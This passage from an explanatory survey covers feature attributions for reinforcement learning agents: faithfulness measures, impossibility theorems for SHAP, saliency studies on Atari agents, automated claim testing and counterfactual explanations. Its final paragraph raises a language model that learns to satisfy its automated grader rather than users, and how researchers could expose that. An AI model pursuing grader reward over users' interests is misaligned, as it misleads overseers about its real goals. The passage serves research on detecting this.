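Their example is a model with four features, each either on or off. With all four on, the output is 20. Turning off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The table shows three explanations of this output, here labelled P, Q and R. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use the top two features of each.

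| Explanation | Attributions to features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **20 − 7 = 13** | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | **20 − 1 = 19** |

Infidelity here is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in output when that feature alone is turned off. P matches those drops exactly, so it has the lowest infidelity. Q scores best on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone preserve more of the output than either of the other pairs. R scores best on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves an output of only 1. Each explanation is the most faithful of the three by one criterion, and measurement error does not explain the disagreement.

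Turning off feature 3 or 4 alone does the least damage, but turning them off as a pair does the most. Engelhardt and colleagues saw the same pattern when they hid several features together. In tasks where one feature can make up for the loss of another, a ranking that does well when researchers hide one feature at a time may do badly when they hide several.

Smaller choices in how accuracy is measured also matter. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning agents, found that gradient-based attributions were significantly more faithful than perturbation-based ones on states made up of named quantities. It scored every method twice, once counting features with large negative attributions as important and once not, and kept the better result. Sarpong and Commey describe another measure, which checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's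 output. SHAP values satisfy this by construction, so a good score is no evidence that the individual attributions are right.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice among such criteria should depend on how people will use the explanation. An operator who wants to know whether a robot can keep working if a sensor breaks should hide that sensor for whole episodes and measure the return. An investigator who wants to know why the robot turned left at a given moment should change the features in that state and see whether the robot still turns left. The same attribution could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

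## What can be proved about the limits of attributions

Several theorems give reason to doubt that a better attribution method would score well everywhere. They cover whole families of methods, whereas the faithfulness scores for walking robots and delivery routes came from particular agents and methods. The counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

### Two models with the same attribution

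Suppose a model has a single feature x, the background is uniform between −1 and 1, and the input to explain is x = 0.5. With only one feature, the conditional and marginal Shapley values both equal the model's output at that input minus its average output over the background.

The first model is f(x) = x. Its average output is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is 0.5. The second model is

g(x) = 1 − x when x is at least 0, and −1/2 when x is below 0

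At 0.5, g also outputs 0.5. Its average is 1/2 over the positive half of the background and −1/2 over the negative half, so its overall average is 0 and the Shapley value is again 0.5. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. If x were a speed limit and the output were acceleration, a car controlled by f would accelerate harder when the limit rose, and a car controlled by g would accelerate less.

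The jump in g at zero isn't essential. If g instead equals 1 + 3x for negative inputs, it is continuous with the same average, and a neural network with two hidden units can compute it.

The opposite can also happen. The absolute value of x equals f for every positive input, but its Shapley value is 0.

| Model | Output at 0.5 | Average over the background | Shapley value | Effect of a small increase in x |
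|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | output rises |
| g(x) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | output falls |
| Absolute value of x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | output rises |

The negative inputs cause the problem. They are far from 0.5 and don't affect what a small change at 0.5 would do, but they help set the average that the Shapley value is measured against.

### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist for almost any question about how a model responds to small changes. They treat the question as a hypothesis test. They fix an input, one of its features and a range around that feature's value, then choose two candidate behaviours, b₀ and b₁. Each behaviour specifies the output as the feature moves through the range and the other features stay fixed. For example, b₀ could be a rising line and b₁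 a falling one. The user sees the attributions of all the features at that input and has to decide which behaviour the model follows. A test is any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of choosing b₁.

Two numbers measure how good a test is. Its specificity is the lowest probability of choosing b₀ among all the models that follow b₀, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of choosing b₁ among all those that follow b₁. The theorem is that, for every test,

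specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attributions can get a total of 1 by flipping a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always answering b₁ (0 + 1). So no way of reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background (the efficiency axiom). It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Marginal SHAP meets both conditions, and integrated gradients does too for suitably smooth models. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result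 for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work.

The theorem also requires that the background sometimes fall outside the chosen range, and that the class of models include ones that follow b₀ or b₁ inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't. For a linear model, SHAP reveals the slope to anyone who knows the input and the background average.

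The proof generalises the example of f and g:

1. Build a model that uses only the chosen feature. Every other feature then gets 0, and the chosen one gets the output at the input minus the average output over the background.
2. Make the model follow b₀ inside the range, which fixes the output at the input.
3. Tilt the line outside the range until the average gives the feature some chosen attribution, such as 0. This works because part of the background lies there.
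4. Build a second model in the same way that follows b₁ and has the same attribution.
5. Any test now has the same probability p of choosing b₁ for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p, so they add up to at most 1.

For the driving agent, the speed limit's share of +1.45 therefore doesn't establish that a slightly higher limit would make the car accelerate harder. The car could hardly accelerate harder in that state, because the action was already about 1, the maximum.

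### Average cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not establish how often the bad cases occur. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They assumed that the background has a mean of zero and that the average of xⁿ over it lies between 1/2 and 1. Under these assumptions, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 differ in sign for between 25 and 50 per cent of the models.

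They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (such as wine and credit records) and three of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they asked whether raising an individual feature increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output varies unusually much when the feature changes. They found the correct answers by running the network with the feature set to each of 20 nearby values.

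SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The first of these tests is somewhat unfair to SHAP because it relies on the rule that a high attribution means raising the feature would raise the output. That rule fails even for f(x) = x, where the Shapley value at x = −0.5 is −0.5 although the output rises with x. A user could correct for this by dividing the attribution by the feature's distance from its background average, which gives the exact slope of a linear model. The experiments didn't include this correction, so they are evidence against a common way of reading SHAP more than against every way. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it fixes the input and allows any test.

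### Asking the model directly

In those experiments, running the network 20 times was enough to answer a question about a feature correctly. Anyone who can run a model can do the same without an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this approach works when the question is well defined and the model's output can't change too abruptly.

Suppose the question is whether changing certain features by up to δ can ever raise the output by at least ε, or never raises it at all. The output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features. The user tries n random changes and answers "yes" if any of them raises the output. This test never gives a false alarm. According to the theorem, it detects a real effect with probability at least

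1 − [1 − (2ε / Lδ)^p]ⁿ

where p is the number of features that change together. Take ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, so that 2ε / Lδ is 0.4. The formula then gives these costs for a 90 per cent chance of detection:

| Features changed together | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 35 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 209 million |

Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 queries for ten features. Their formula is a little optimistic because it counts inputs on both sides of the point where the effect is largest. If that point is in a corner of the permitted range, the factor of 2 drops out of the formula and ten features need about 22 million queries.

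The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and they proved that no other way of choosing queries avoids this in the worst case. It also grows when the effect is smaller, the range is wider or the output can change more steeply. But direct querying needs few queries for one or two features. Computing the SHAP values in their experiments on tables could take up to 50,000 runs of the network per input (500 sampled subsets times 100 background states).

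Finding out what an agent would do next, such as whether agent B would stop for a pedestrian at a green light, takes one pass through the policy network. Finding out its return takes much more computation, because each query requires running an episode, or many episodes if chance affects the outcome. In either case, someone has to think of the question first, and nobody can try every combination of pixels in a video frame.

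### Correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking agrees with the attributions of the model it describes, and a stable one stays the same when the model is retrained. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties, which is a different meaning of "complete" from the one in the previous theorem.

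If two correlated features carry nearly the same information, training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful and complete ranking must place the first feature higher for one model and the second higher for the other. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so it can't also be faithful and complete. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

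When two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order up to half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68 per cent. They restore stability by training many models and averaging their SHAP values, which brings interchangeable features to nearly equal scores, so the ranking reports a tie. The number of models needed is about

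2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true average gap between the two features' attributions and σ is how much that gap varies from one model to another. If σ is three times Δ, 25 models are enough. If Δ is zero, no number of models will separate the features, and a tie is the right answer.

Averaging removes only the variation from retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) also lists random choices of feature subsets and background data as causes of differences in SHAP results.

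A tie is useful to someone who wants to know which information a task provides, but it can mislead someone checking one agent. In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle might well tie when averaged over many agents, yet only an agent that follows the ball can still play when the opponent's paddle is hidden. An unstable but faithful attribution would be more useful here, because the person needs to find out how the agents differ. Training 25 agents also takes a lot of compute when each needs millions of steps.

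### Credit for irrelevant features

Another group of critics argues that Shapley values can be misleading even for a single, fully known model. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features that are each 0 or 1:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

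The input to explain is the first row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of features whose values guarantee the output. By this definition, feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

With all four rows equally likely, the average output is 3/4 if neither feature is known, 1 if only feature 1 is known, 5/4 if only feature 2 is known, and 1 if both are. The Shapley values are

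- feature 1: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 0
- feature 2: ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The irrelevant feature therefore gets all the credit, and the feature that guarantees the output gets none. Conditional and marginal values are the same here because the features are independent. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases with continuous features and smoothly changing outputs, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can also rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in functions with arbitrarily many yes-or-no features.

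He and Shaposhnik acknowledge that studies have found limitations in SHAP, but defend it by pointing to its wide use and its contribution to discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues, who quote this defence, reply that popularity doesn't establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of the many papers that rely on SHAP.

A better defence is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. Feature 2 does affect the output when feature 1 is 0, and Shapley values count such cases because they compare the output with an average over all the rows. Feature 1 gets a Shapley value of 0 because its two effects, +1/4 and −1/4, cancel. The critics reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that their definition of relevance follows one that researchers in logic-based reasoning have studied since the 1990s. That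 supports the definition, but it doesn't show that SHAP was meant to measure the same thing. The example does refute the common interpretation that a value of zero means a feature doesn't matter to the decision.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem to the usual characteristic function rather than to Shapley values as a whole, and proposes a replacement in which v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. With this function, feature 1 in the example gets a Shapley value of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from SHAP and from this version on 11 datasets, using a score that is 1 when the top features match. The average score was 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers but about 0 for images of handwritten digits.

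This version would distinguish the two agents at the traffic light. At a green light with a clear road, both features are needed to guarantee that agent A goes, so each gets 0.5. The light alone guarantees that agent B goes, so it gets 1. But checking a guarantee over every possible input is often infeasible for a complex model, so Létoffé and colleagues check only a sample of inputs. If the sample contained only situations from training, either feature alone would seem to guarantee that the car goes, and each feature would get 0.5 for both agents. To distinguish the agents, the sample would have to include the dangerous situation, a pedestrian at a green light.

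### How far the theorems reach

None of these results depends on a complex task, since models with one or two features are enough for the counterexamples. A user can plot g and see that it falls at 0.5, but can't plot a model with 36 interacting features, and so is more likely to rely on the attribution alone.

But the theorems concern particular questions and mostly worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a network can have a misleading attribution, not that training an agent tends to produce one. Real policies may not have the reversal found in g, where a local increase turns into a decrease. For example, a car's acceleration might rise steadily with the speed limit across all the limits it encounters. SHAP still did badly in their experiments on networks trained on real data, but those networks were classifiers and predictors, and the tests didn't correct for the feature's position.

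An experiment could settle this for a given kind of agent. Researchers would train several dozen agents, collect states that the agents visit, and query the agents directly to find out whether a small increase in each feature raises or lowers the action. They would then measure how often SHAP, with the correction, gives the same answer, and compare it with the plain gradient and with guessing. The final test should use different agents from those used to choose the method, and should include some states from changed conditions, where shortcuts cause failures. If SHAP did well across tasks and random seeds, people would have reason to trust it for that question and that kind of agent, even without a guarantee.

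## Using attributions to form hypotheses

Testing an agent directly works well for one or two features at a time, but someone first has to choose which features to test. An attribution might help with that choice even if it is a poor guide to why the agent acted. This use is exploratory, whereas using an attribution to assert why the agent acted is explanatory. If a saliency map highlights the score display in a video game, an exploratory user would change the displayed score and watch what the agent does, while an explanatory user would say that the agent is following the score. Exploratory use is safer because a misleading map leads only to a wasted test, rather than to a wrong explanation that may go uncorrected.

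### Claims about Atari agents

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* reviewed 46 published claims based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further experimental evidence. In one of the three, researchers inferred from their visualisations that an agent playing Seaquest hadn't learned to surface its submarine for air when oxygen ran low. They then ran more games and found that suffocation was the main cause of death. In the other two cases, researchers altered the image. They put an extra pellet next to a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual path, and the agent left it uneaten, which suggested that it had memorised its route. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships.

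Many of the other claims are too vague to test. One, also about Seaquest, is that a diver is "noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". It is hard to think of an observation that would count against a misunderstanding. Atrey and colleagues recommend writing such claims in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

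In the diver example, X could be divers, R a representation that treats divers and enemies alike, and B firing at divers about as often as at enemies. A researcher could take a few hundred states with an enemy in the line of fire and make two altered copies of each, replacing the enemy with a diver in one and with empty water in the other. The claim fails if the agent fires at enemies but rarely at divers. It also fails if the agent fires just as often at empty water, because the agent then isn't responding to the diver.

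### Moved bricks, false scores and nearby enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of this form on agents they had trained themselves. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object, so they could change the game state instead of painting over pixels. They drew three kinds of saliency map for each altered state, using gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

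Atrey and colleagues' first claim was about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents are well known for digging a tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. The tunnel was highly salient, which seemed to support the idea that the agent aims at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and expected the highlight to move with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when they shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained this, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the highlight still didn't follow the tunnel. Its strength seems to have depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. This undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it doesn't settle whether the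 agent does, because the experiment measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, although a person doesn't need the score to play. Atrey and colleagues hypothesised that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, which could work because Amidar is deterministic. They altered the display in four ways:

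- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- changing it to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and subtracting 1 to 20 at every step

They averaged results over the first 1,000 steps of 50 runs. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.29. Changes in saliency therefore accounted for at most about 8 per cent of the variation in the change in reward.

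In Amidar, the map did suggest a useful hypothesis to test. Few people would think of testing the score display, and changing it harmed the agent's performance. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was doing well or badly, so it gave little idea of how the agent used the score. Part of the harm may also have come from unfamiliar inputs, such as a score of 3,000 at the start of a game.

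The third claim was that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because Amidar's enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, the object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, but the blur maps showed a weak one for all five enemies, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. This relation mostly disappeared when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away. With object masking, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero, and with blurring, only one of the five was statistically significant, at −0.13. Something else that varies with distance during play, such as the part of the board the enemy is in, may have produced the original pattern.

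### Proposing claims and testing them automatically

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this kind of work with a method called Faithful Agentic XAI, or FAX (XAI is short for explainable AI). SHAP and a language model propose claims about an agent, and tests on the agent's policy decide which claims survive. FAX answers a user's question in four steps:

1. The language model calls explanation tools, including SHAP and a summary of the most important moments in the current episode.
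2. It drafts an answer from their outputs.
3. It splits the draft into separate claims and runs up to three tests on each claim that lacks direct evidence. A test edits the state and runs the policy on the result, or looks for a small edit that changes the action.
4. It writes a final answer that keeps the claims that passed, removes or rewrites those that failed, and omits or hedges those that remain unclear.

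The draft might include the claim, for example, that the agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and test whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the iron in view didn't trigger the action. The agent might still have learned to make pickaxes because they led to iron during training, and this test can't detect that.

Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark on Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They trained three agents with different rewards. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Each of the benchmark's 41 scenarios consists of an agent, a state and a question such as "When will the model sleep?" A good answer has to describe the particular agent, since general knowledge of the game applies equally to all three.

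To score an answer, a second language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each prediction pairs an edit to the state with the action the agent should then take if the answer is right. The benchmark runs the policy on the edited states, and the score is the fraction of predictions that match the agent's choices.

| What the user receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw outputs of the explanation tools | 0.20 |
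| Language model's answer, without tools | 0.14 |
| Language model's answer, with tools used freely | 0.18 |
| FAX's draft, without tests | 0.17 |
| FAX's draft, revised after general reflection | 0.18 |
| FAX's final answer | 0.46 |

A score of 0.46 doesn't mean that 46 per cent of the statements in the answer are true, because a true statement can lead to a wrong prediction. For example, "the agent values iron" doesn't determine which of Crafter's 17 actions the agent will take in an edited state. The second language model can also reason badly. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a smaller one, FAX's score fell to 0.28, although the agents hadn't changed. The predictions also differ between answers, so an answer that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes a broad strategy. Some predictions may also be easy because FAX's answers can include the results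 of edits it has already tried. The scores are therefore best used to compare methods under the same evaluator.

The comparison suggests that testing the claims mattered. In a separate scoring run, FAX scored 0.22 higher than the version that only reflected on the same drafts, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.16 to 0.28, and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no version that made as many extra queries without aiming them at particular claims. Some of the gain could therefore come simply from knowing more about what the agent does. They also didn't remove SHAP while keeping the tests, so it is unclear whether SHAP's suggestions were any better than those the language model would have made alone.

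### How a ranking could save work

Testing every feature separately is affordable for most agents whose states are lists of named quantities. Testing combinations soon becomes impractical:

| Task | Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| Ant | 27 | 351 | 2,925 |
| Crafter | 104 | 5,356 | 182,104 |

In their blinding experiments, Engelhardt and colleagues hid each feature for 100 episodes. At that rate, hiding every pair and triple of the ant's features would take 327,600 episodes. If an attribution ranking narrowed the search to six features, hiding all 15 pairs and 20 triples would take 3,500 episodes.

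Ranking features first narrows the search for important combinations only if those combinations consist of highly ranked features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of this kind in language and image-captioning models in *ProxySPEX*. They listed the strongest interactions (effects of several features together) and then dropped one feature at a time from each. On average, more than 80 per cent of the resulting smaller combinations were also on the list. Someone who starts with the strongest single features and adds others could therefore find most of the important combinations in such a model.

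It is uncertain whether agents have the same structure. Their features often include pairs that back each other up. Shapley values can credit both features in such a pair, but the ranking doesn't show that they are backups. A search limited to the top six features could also miss low-ranked ones that keep the robot from falling over, like those Engelhardt and colleagues found.

Butler and colleagues' method hides random combinations of features, fits a set of decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the strong interactions from the trees. The features it selected affected the output over 20 per cent more than those selected by a method that considers each feature separately. If thousands of runs are feasible, searching for combinations directly, as this method does, may be better than ranking features first.

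### When attributions point to the wrong place

A misleading attribution can be worse than none, because people may test the wrong features and then feel reassured when they find nothing. Adebayo and colleagues planted cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. When they added the cue to an image that a model had placed in another class, the faulty models moved the image to the cue's class more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for the normal models.

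They then measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a hospital tag, the four attribution methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on the faulty model, but also between 0.73 and 0.81 on the normal model, which didn't rely on the tag. Someone with only one of these models could hardly tell from the map whether it relied on the tag.

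Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who didn't know about the possible cues, the median rating for the faulty models was 4 without any explanation and 3 with an attribution map. The maps seem to have made these participants slightly more cautious, but 3 is still the middle of the scale. Participants who knew about the cues also gave a median of 3 with the maps. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who wants to confirm a suspected cue to compute attributions for inputs that contain it. However, an agent's ordinary episodes may not include a case that would reveal which cue it uses. In standard CoinRun levels, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level.

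Saliency maps can also lead many people to the same wrong idea. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing lives as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of single decisions and asked which goal the agent had. With saliency maps, people were right 22.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often guessed that the agent trying to lose lives wanted to eat dots. With a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation, accuracy was 53 per cent.

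A newer test is more encouraging. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on data in which one sound regularly came with another, such as applause with laughter. They computed attributions for 30 clips per class and kept only the most important tenth of each clip. They then used six audio-language models to describe the remaining fragments and a language model to look for descriptions that recurred within a class, so nobody had to name a suspected cue.

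Of five classifiers trained on such data, four had learned the shortcut, since they did significantly worse when the accompanying sound was absent. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, in which wind accompanied birdsong, it gave only the vague description "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had trained on dogs with clocks in the background but hadn't learned to rely on the clocks, and the method's descriptions correctly left them out. This suggests that the attributions did more than list the sounds in the clips. But a classifier trained on applause without laughter got the odd descriptions "explosion" and "beep", which could lead someone to look for shortcuts that don't exist.

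Bolaños and colleagues may have done better than Adebayo and colleagues because they pooled many attributions, and because a fragment of laughter is easier to name than a highlighted patch of an X-ray, but five pairs of sounds are too few to be sure. For agents, researchers could similarly collect highlighted objects from thousands of frames and look for ones that recur before the same action. This could reveal a cue such as the score display in Amidar, but would be less likely to reveal a shortcut based on a pattern of movement over time.

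### Comparing exploration with cheaper searches

Exploration with attributions is worthwhile if it finds more real faults than random choice or simple ablation (hiding features one at a time) for the same total cost. The total has to include the cost of computing the attributions. Suppose a researcher can afford B tests, and the attributions cost as much as c of them. If a fraction p of randomly chosen tests reveal a fault, and a fraction q of the tests suggested by the attributions do, then the attributions pay off when

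(B − c) × q > B × p

If 200 tests are possible and computing the attributions takes the place of 50, q has to be at least a third higher than p. If it takes the place of 150, q has to be more than four times p. For the ant, simple ablation produces its own ranking with only 27 tests, so it may be a harder baseline to beat than random choice. In Kim and Park's robot-arm experiment, Shapley values did only slightly better than replacing one input at a time.

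*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares programs that search for situations in which an agent crashes. Random testing outperformed many of the more elaborate methods, but guidance helped more as tasks grew more complex. A method that searches for many different kinds of crash came third on two simpler control tasks and second on CARLA, a driving simulator. Its guidance came from the variety of the failures rather than from attributions, but the result still suggests that the case for guided exploration is strongest in complex tasks, where people also find attributions hardest to judge.

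A language model can also propose shortcuts without attributions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) had one read unlabelled training examples and write small programs that detect recurring patterns, such as a negative word. It kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data, then edited the texts to remove each pattern and checked whether the classifier's output changed. These edits confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for the language model BERT and 6 for a similar model, RoBERTa. The same approach could work on recordings of an agent's environment. In Pong, for example, anyone can find without attributions that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are closely correlated, which is already a good reason to hide the paddle.

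Researchers can reserve some tests for features below the top of a ranking. To find the parts of a language model that affect its output, *AtP* (2024) recommends ranking the parts with a quick estimate, testing the top ones and then testing random groups of the rest. The random tests give a statistical limit on how large an effect the ranking could have missed. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared two ways of using the same amount of computation on a similar problem. The first made exact measurements only of the parts with the largest estimated effects. The second made some of its measurements on a sample from the whole ranking and used the errors it found to correct the remaining estimates. The second method reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on three tasks. For an agent, a researcher could reserve perhaps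 a quarter of the tests for randomly chosen features. If those tests reveal as many faults as the tests at the top, the ranking isn't helping to find faults.

### What a passed test establishes

If an attribution suggests that an agent depends on a feature, and changing the feature changes the action as predicted, then the policy's output depends on that feature in the tested states, under that particular change. This result is much better evidence than the attribution, since the prediction could have failed. A failed prediction is less decisive, because the agent may have switched to another feature that carries the same information.

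When a researcher tests many hypotheses, some will pass by chance. If none of the ant's 351 pairs had a real effect, testing them all at the usual 5 per cent significance level would still produce about 18 false positives. The researcher should therefore repeat the successful tests in new states. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly checked their correlations in a second part of the data.

A replicated result can still fit several explanations of what the agent has learned. In Amidar, the agent might use the score as a clock, as an index to memorised moves or as a rough measure of how much of the board it has covered. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the agent uses the score as an index to memorised moves, showing it a score from an earlier point in the game should make it repeat the moves it made then. If the agent uses the score only as a rough measure of progress, small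 changes in the score should hardly affect its moves.

We also can't tell whether the agent is sound just from knowing that it depends on the score. During training, the score always matched the agent's progress, so relying on it did no harm. The agent would fail in a version of the game that hides the score, but that matters only if people plan to use it there.

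## Explanations from behaviour, rewards and readable policies

Other kinds of explanation examine an agent's behaviour, its predicted rewards or a readable version of its policy. They address more directly what an agent would do in an unfamiliar situation and what reward it predicts from a move, neither of which can be learned just from knowing that the Amidar agent depends on the displayed score. These explanations still require knowledge of the task, but not of how much each feature should matter.

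### Counterfactual states and rollouts

A counterfactual state is the smallest realistic change to a state that makes the agent choose a different action. For the car at 270 metres, it might be the same road with a lower speed limit. A program looks for a state s′ as close as possible to the original state s, subject to

π(s′) ≠ π(s)

Anyone can confirm the result by running the policy on s′. In 2021, Olson and others altered images of Atari games in this way, as Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) note in *From Explainability to Interpretability*.

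The explanation depends on which counterfactual states count as "realistic", as the two agents at the traffic light show. At a green light with a clear road, agent A would stop if the light turned red or if a pedestrian stepped out, so either change gives a counterfactual state. Agent B would stop only if the light turned red, and this difference reveals B's fault. But if the program accepts only states that resemble the training data, the only alternative is a red light with a pedestrian in the road, and the explanation is the same for both agents. The user therefore has to know which unfamiliar situations are possible. The user also has to choose a measure of distance, for example by deciding whether a change of 1 metre per second in speed is larger or smaller than 10 metres of road.

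A counterfactual state explains a single decision. To see where a series of decisions leads, researchers can use a rollout, which means running the policy for many steps from a chosen starting state. Langosco and colleagues used rollouts to test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall. Researchers can often score a rollout by its return alone, so the method also works on tasks that no person can do well.

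Rollouts can also put an upper limit on the failure rate. If n rollouts from randomly chosen states all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 300 successes suggest a rate below 1 per cent. This limit applies only to the kind of state sampled. For example, success on 300 new CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not limit the failure rate on levels with the coin elsewhere.

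### Summaries of important moments

Nobody can watch thousands of episodes, so some methods select a few clips in which the agent's choice matters most. One measure of importance is the highest Q-value in a state minus the average over all actions. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8, the difference is 0.1 and the choice barely affects the expected return. If the values are 10, 2 and 0, the difference is 6 and a wrong choice would greatly reduce the expected return.

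In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested a summary method of this kind, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, on agents that play Pacman. Participants saw either important moments or states likely to come up in ordinary play, with or without saliency maps. They judged which of two agents played better and described an agent's strategy. People who saw the important moments did significantly better on both tasks. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, though there was some evidence that the maps helped people identify what information an agent relied on.

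These results fit those of Towers and colleagues, whose participants identified an agent's goal far more often from a video than from a saliency map. Saliency maps seem to help somewhat more with image classifiers. In earlier studies that Huber and colleagues cite, people predicted a classifier's decisions better with the maps than without them, but were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

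HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects moments by the agent's value estimates, so it can leave out a danger the agent hasn't learned to recognise. It also shows only states the agent visits, so a summary of the CoinRun agent in standard levels would show it dodging buzzsaws and reaching the coin. And viewers have to be able to tell good play from bad, which is easy enough in Pacman but not when an agent is controlling a fusion plasma.

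### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores its answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that tries to satisfy users and one that tries to satisfy the grader behave identically, like the two agents at the traffic light. A researcher can tell them apart only by creating a situation in which the grader rewards something other than what users want.

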